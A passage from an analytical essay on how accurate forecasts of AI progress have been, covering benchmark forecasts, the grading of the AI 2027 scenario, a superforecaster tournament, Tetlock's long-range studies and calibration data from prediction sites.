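Steinhardt also checked whether the improvement on MATH came from the sources he had expected. He had expected about 14 points, mostly from better ways of combining answers, more training data and better prompting. The actual gain was about 18 points, and he attributes roughly 8 of them to training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, which he had not clearly anticipated. He had also forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. His forecast was good partly because he had allowed for improvements he could not name.

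### Forecasts for 2026 that results have overtaken

LEAP's questions about the best results of 2026 stay open until the end of the year. Some forecasts are already known to be too low, because the record score has passed them and won't fall unless it is revised.

The clearest case is LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), where GPT-5.2 solved five problems and scored 33%, while the median expert had forecast 14% for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute confirms that the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher. The median expert had not expected 33% until the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it within weeks. However, the previous leaders had solved three different problems between them, which suggests that the jump to five was smaller than the scores imply.

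METR's 80% time horizon similarly surprised forecasters. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The record had risen by 1.05 doublings in 18 days, close to the 1.18 doublings the median expert expected over eight months. The result also exceeded the public's median forecast of three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute does not separate the forecasts made before and after 8 May, so it is unclear how many respondents knew about the result when they answered.

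### The first nine months of *AI 2027*

A scenario lays out a single path, with dates and numbers along the way. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded its predictions for the rest of that year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. A value of 1 means progress kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

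They estimated that overall progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, actual progress was about three months behind the scenario by the end of 2025.

The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected. To keep these from dominating, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first and then across them, which gives 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the less flattering figure, which counts in their favour, but nobody independent has repeated the grading.

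The scenario's errors varied widely. In it, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was expected. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the timelines model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw only the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast they received. The 1.04 figure is more relevant to judging the model itself.

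The forecast for how much AI speeds up software research also received a low grade, mainly because the starting point changed. After a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of the year was then about the same as their original estimate for the beginning. One of them later conceded on the AI Futures Project's blog that this had arguably made the grade too harsh.

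### Two to three years ahead

The longest-range forecasts that have resolved come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and biology. They received incentives for accuracy and for persuading one another. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

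Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to AI outcomes that later occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
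| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A benchmark score can take many values, so these figures presumably give the probability of a result at least as high as the actual one. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. All four of the superforecasters' figures were at or below 20.1%. A well-calibrated forecaster would have about a 1 in 600 chance of four figures that low if the outcomes were independent, and about a 1 in 5 chance if one cause drove them all. The actual chance is between these two, because all four outcomes depended on the same improvement in language models.

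The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology over a similar period. The median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. So neither general pessimism about technology nor the length of the forecast can explain the direction of their errors.

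Across all 38 questions, individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This result applies poorly to AI benchmarks because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules are hard to beat on both.

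Much of the superforecasters' error on MATH was already apparent in the first stage of the tournament. Steinhardt reports that their 95th percentile for 2024 was then only 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50%, a result he thinks they had overlooked. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage. By then, the AI experts' median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own.

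On MMLU, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, five months after the tournament ended. That August, the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. One tournament participant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had abstained from the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. So part of the superforecasters' difficulty was that they were predicting 2024 scores without knowing how good the best models already were.

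### How much the forecast horizon explains

The survey for 2025 looks much more accurate than the tournament, and its forecast horizon was less than half as long. But the two also differ in almost everything else, including how their organisers reported the results. Epoch AI compares median forecasts with outcomes, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that forecasters assigned to the outcomes. A median can look inaccurate even when the forecaster was suitably unsure, and a low probability does not show how many points the forecaster missed by.

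Interval coverage allows a rough comparison with the survey. An 80% interval normally leaves 10% at each end. The superforecasters gave less than 10% to three of the four AI outcomes, so a matching interval would have contained only one. The experts' interval would have contained three, or 75%, close to the survey's 81% for 2025. Four related outcomes are too few to establish much, and a group's combined probability is not the same as a collection of individual intervals. Still, coverage differed more between experts and superforecasters at the same horizon than between the experts and the survey's respondents at different horizons.

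Who makes the forecasts may matter as much as how far ahead they forecast. The respondents for 2025 mostly followed AI closely and expected rapid progress. Nobody asked them and the tournament's superforecasters the same questions at the same time, so a crowd like the 2025 respondents might have given higher forecasts in 2022, and the superforecasters might have forecast too low for 2025 even a year ahead.

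The tournament's participants also made their forecasts earlier, before GPT-4 and reasoning models appeared, while the respondents for 2025 had already seen the first reasoning models, and many had seen o3. The Olympiad result came ten months after the first reasoning models, which fits the idea that those models surprised the tournament's participants. The MMLU result fits it less well, because GPT-4 had reached a very high score 18 months before reasoning models appeared.

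A comment under *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* cites an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions, which found weak evidence that the community had expected more progress than occurred. Forecasters' record of underestimating progress could look less one-sided with a different choice of questions or years.

Benchmark ceilings make long-range forecasts look more accurate than they are. A forecaster might expect the frontier to reach 150 ECI points, but it reaches 170. On the hypothetical easy benchmark from earlier, the predicted score would be 95% and the actual score 99.8%, an error of about 5 percentage points. On the hard benchmark, the same 20-point ECI error would produce an error of 44 percentage points. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so the ceiling is more likely to affect a three-year forecast than a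 one-year forecast.

A fair test of the horizon would compare forecasts of one benchmark, by the same people on the same date, for different years. Hypermind's forecasts of MATH from August 2021 come close:

| Date judged | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome odds ÷ forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 8.6 |

The forecast error grew from 38 percentage points after ten months to 49 after two years. On the odds scale, which is closer to capability, most of the two-year error had already appeared at ten months because of Minerva's score. In their four-year forecast, the forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, but the best models passed that level about two years early.

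Forecasts on other subjects give better evidence that accuracy falls as people forecast further ahead. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. On AI benchmarks, the superforecasters of 2022 had no such advantage over the experts.

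The record of AI benchmark forecasts supports at most the conclusion that a longer forecast leaves more time for a jump in scores, like those from Minerva, GPT-4 or o3. The error depends heavily on whether such a jump occurs, and a jump can make a one-year forecast as wrong as a three-year one. The tournament's participants also forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2030, so the same people's accuracy could be compared at a second horizon. But MMLU scores had already reached 86.4% in 2023, so the 2030 score can be only slightly higher than the 2024 score, however far AI has advanced by then.

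## Whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy

People deciding whose five-year forecast of the ECI to believe usually have only the forecasters' track records over a few months or a year. Those records help only if the abilities that make short-term forecasts accurate also improve accuracy over five years.

Some of the skills that make short-term forecasts accurate help at any horizon. These include looking up the latest figures, starting from how often similar things have happened, claiming no more confidence than the evidence supports, and having a sound model of what drives progress.

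Short-term results can also rule out views that are already wrong. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 believed AI progress was slowing and expected the frontier to rise only 7 points a year from GPT-5's 150. This implies a score of 156 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, so the forecast missed by more than four times the usual scatter around the trend. The forecaster could still be right about 2030, but would have to explain why the slowdown had not yet appeared.

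The opposing argument is that a good short-term record mostly shows that a forecaster knows how fast AI capabilities are improving now. Over five years, the outcome depends much more on trend breaks and limits, such as AI systems taking over research or a shortage of electricity. In a year without a trend break, a forecaster who has studied those possibilities and one who has ignored them can make the same forecast and get the same score.

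Long forecasts also require people to add up risks over time. If the chance of an event in one period is f, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If trend breaks occur once every three years on average, the chance of at least one is about 8% in any three months but 81% over five years. It is therefore hard to tell from short-term scores whether a forecaster is ignoring breaks.

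### Two forecasters who agree for a year

Take two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Ben. Anna expects the frontier to keep rising by 14 points a year. Ben expects the pace to fall steadily, from 14 points a year now to 2 points a year in five years' time. After h years, they expect these total rises:

Anna: 14h

Ben: 14h − 1.2h²

After one year, they expect 14 and 12.8 points, which is nearly the same. After five years, they expect 70 and 40.

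Suppose results scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a result misses Anna's forecast by a points and Ben's by b points, Bayes' rule gives the new odds that Anna is right:

new odds = old odds × exp[(b² − a²) ÷ (2 × 1.5²)]

The table starts from even odds and assumes that a single result, at the time shown, lands exactly on Anna's curve.

| Time of the result | Gap between forecasts | Odds multiplied by | Probability that Anna is right |
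|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 points | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 1 year | 1.2 points | 1.4 | 58% |
| 18 months | 2.7 points | 5.1 | 83% |
| 2 years | 4.8 points | 167 | 99% |

A perfect one-year forecast therefore raises the probability that Anna's curve is correct only from 50% to 58%. Even if her curve is correct, scatter will make Ben's one-year forecast closer than hers about a third of the time. Using more results from the same year helps a little. Seven evenly spaced records, all exactly on Anna's curve, would raise the probability to 65% if their errors were independent.

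The two-year figure looks decisive only because the calculation treats both curves as exact. If Anna's and Ben's two-year forecasts each have a standard deviation of 4 points, the same result multiplies the odds by about 2 and gives Anna a 67% chance of being right.

Ben might also expect a sudden slowdown instead of a gradual one. If he thinks growth will stay at 14 points a year for two years and then drop to 4, his five-year forecast is again 30 points below Anna's. No result from the first two years can then shift the odds between them.

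### Short-term scores and long-term beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants in the 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The short-term results therefore gave no reason to favor either the pessimists' or the optimists' long-term forecasts.

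This does not test whether accurate short-term forecasters are also accurate in the long term, because nobody knows yet whose risk estimates are right. The best forecasters' estimates could be clustered more closely around the correct answer without being more pessimistic or optimistic on average than everyone else's.

The tournament could also have missed a real link. Its participants were all fairly good. The most and least accurate types of participant were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.25 would be measured as only 0.14.

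The tournament's questions for 2030 will not all be equally useful for judging the same people at a longer horizon. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both groups thought "no" far more likely, but that answer would barely distinguish them, because superforecasters gave it only 1.09 times the probability that experts did. A "yes" would be much stronger evidence in the experts' favour, since they gave it nine times the probability that superforecasters did.

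Epoch AI made a similar comparison using AI Digest's survey for 2025, dividing respondents into those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later. On the benchmark questions, where a higher score is better, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), and that p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to +0.24 for the difference. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the lack of a significant difference was not just a result of surveying too few people.

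A year of benchmark results therefore did little to settle the disagreement over human-level AI, partly because forecasters also disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expected human-level AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away.

### Records from outside AI

Other fields have had more time to collect long-range results, but few of those results are usable. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that he could learn little from it. Most forecasters had given no probabilities, and studies rarely compared their forecasts with a simple rule. Many were also too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between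 1972 and 1988.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study, but its graders treated forecasts of a level as forecasts of a date. For example, a 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women would be in work in 1990, and the actual share was 58.5%. The graders marked this wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Graders could misjudge a forecast of an ECI score in the same way.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has produced better records. In notes to his article for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser reports results from Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting. Experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one to two years, and about 13% over periods of mostly three to five years. Muehlhauser found this decline smaller than he had expected, although people often cite the work as evidence that accuracy falls to chance within five years.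 These figures are group averages, so they can't show whether the same individuals did well at both horizons.

Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, were for one to six months ahead. Superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as they were 125 days before, while ordinary forecasters were close to chance at 375 days. The superforecasters' skill, shown mostly over months, therefore lasted to about a year, which is still far short of five years.

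The best evidence for longer periods is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they did the same for changes to national borders. The table compares the results of specialists in each subject with those of well-educated generalists, averaged over the three horizons.

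| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score | Error added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists were more accurate than generalists only on nuclear weapons, where accuracy also declined more slowly. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters who do better early on lose accuracy more slowly. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, found that the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons grew with the forecast horizon. Across random pairs of one country that became a nuclear power within 25 years and one that did not, specialists had given the new nuclear power the higher probability 97% of the time, and generalists 89%.

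This supports the idea that skill carries over, but it rests on very little data. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues picked subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

The horizons also overlap. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 counted as an event for the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so anyone who foresaw them scored well on all three. Forecasts of the ECI overlap too, because the rise over five years includes the rise over the first year. A fairer test of long-range skill would score only the rise after that year.

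Other results from the same study are evidence against skill simply carrying over from short to long horizons. Forecasters raised their probabilities too little as the period lengthened. If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over 5 years implies a 41% chance over 25, but most people who gave 10% or more for 5 years gave less for 25 years than their 5-year forecast implied. A method of combining forecasts designed to draw out each person's private information worked best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because the differences between forecasters at 25 years are mostly noise.

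A single event could also have reversed the ranking. The nuclear specialists gave lower probabilities of nuclear war than the generalists, and since none happened, their Brier score was 0.01, against 0.06 for the generalists. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the best forecasters in calm periods may do worst when something dramatic happens. Similarly, a large break in the ECI's trend could worsen the scores of forecasters who had done well by extrapolating it.

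### Why long questions can look easy

Forecasting websites have thousands of resolved questions, and on some sites long-range forecasts appear more accurate than short-range ones. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, analysed about 47,500 forecasts from PredictionBook, where people record predictions and judge the outcomes themselves. The last column shows the Brier score the same probabilities would have earned if perfectly calibrated.

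| Time to resolution | Brier score | Expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Both columns fall by about the same amount, so forecasters were no better calibrated on the long questions. They gave more confident answers, probably because the questions were easier. Dillon's explanation is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups reverses in the pooled data. Forecasts on any one question get worse the earlier people make them, but people tend to ask easier questions about the distant future.

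On Metaculus, which has stricter rules for writing and resolving questions, longer forecasts were slightly worse. The community forecast had a Brier score of 0.151 when less than a year remained and about 0.17 when more time remained. Metaculus disputes a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI questions were close to chance. Its analysis found a Brier score of 0.207 on those questions, which is 17% better than always answering 50%. That average does not show how accuracy on AI questions changes with the forecast horizon.

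On both sites, distant events happened less often than people expected. The correction that Dillon fitted to PredictionBook turns a forecast of 60% into 55% for events less than a year away, but into 41% for events more than five years away. Dillon doesn't recommend applying it as a general rule. For example, it would have made the tournament's forecasts of AI benchmarks worse, because participants already gave too little probability to the results that occurred.

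Early resolution causes a different distortion. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether something will happen within five years, each with a well-calibrated forecast of 50%. If the 50 events that happen are spread evenly over the period, ten questions resolve "yes" in the first year. None resolve "no", because a "no" can't be settled until the deadline. Someone who checks the resolved questions after a year would see that every event happened and wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too low.

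The same thing affects the evidence on AI. The forecasts for 2026 that have already failed could only have failed by being too low. The tournament's question about when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad could resolve by mid-2025 only because AI had won it. The apparent tendency to underestimate AI therefore comes partly from which questions resolve first. But forecasters also underestimated AI on the MATH and MMLU questions, which had fixed dates and so don't have this problem.

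### Ways to get feedback sooner

Researchers have proposed several ways to learn about long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identify slow feedback and the lack of good stand-ins for long-run outcomes as obstacles. For human-level AI, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts and tournaments on intermediate milestones.

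Milestones 6 to 24 months away are useful only where rival views imply different results by then. If Ben expects a gradual slowdown, a question about the ECI in six months is nearly useless for testing his view against Anna's, and one about the ECI in two years is much better. Questions about causes may distinguish the two views sooner. If Ben expects a slowdown because electricity will run short, he should expect delays to data centres before any effect on the index.

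Tetlock and colleagues recommend that opponents design such tests together and state in advance how far each result would change their minds. Suppose Ben gives a 50% chance that growth in training compute will fall below threefold next year, and Anna gives 10%. If it does, the odds should shift towards Ben by a factor of five. If it doesn't, they should shift towards Anna by a factor of 1.8. Even a fall below threefold would confirm only half of Ben's argument, because better algorithms might keep the index rising anyway.

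Conditional questions can test the reasoning behind a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of building a bomb if it does. A question that starts "if the regime survives" would reveal this difference.

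An ECI version could ask forecasters to predict the frontier's ECI score at the end of 2029 if compute growth halves, and again if it does not. Asking both questions ensures that one of the forecasts can be checked for accuracy. If the condition had a 20% chance of being met, asking only the first question would leave an 80% chance that the forecast could not be checked. The outcome still would not prove that compute made the difference, because whatever caused companies to buy fewer chips might also have slowed their research.

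The most direct test would be to ask the same people to forecast the ECI at several horizons, and to repeat this every three months. After six years, this would give 24 results at three months, 21 at one year, 13 at three years and 5 at five years. But the five longest forecasts would all cover the same four years, so one trend break could sharply worsen or improve the accuracy of all five. Adding more people would not solve this, because after an upward break the people with the highest forecasts would look the most skilful, whatever their reasons.

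Organisers can remove the advantage of picking easy questions by subtracting the average score on each question, as long as enough people answered it. Muehlhauser mentions a proposal by Bo and colleagues to estimate forecasters' skill and questions' difficulty together using item response theory, which the ECI also uses. But this method assumes that all the answers depend on one kind of skill. If short and long forecasts call for different skills, the estimates would be misleading about whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy.

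Organisers can also score forecasters within days by rewarding them for predicting what another well-informed group will forecast. This encourages people to think carefully about questions that won't resolve for decades, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. For example, in 2022 a superforecaster could have scored very well by predicting that the others would give AI about a 2% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025.
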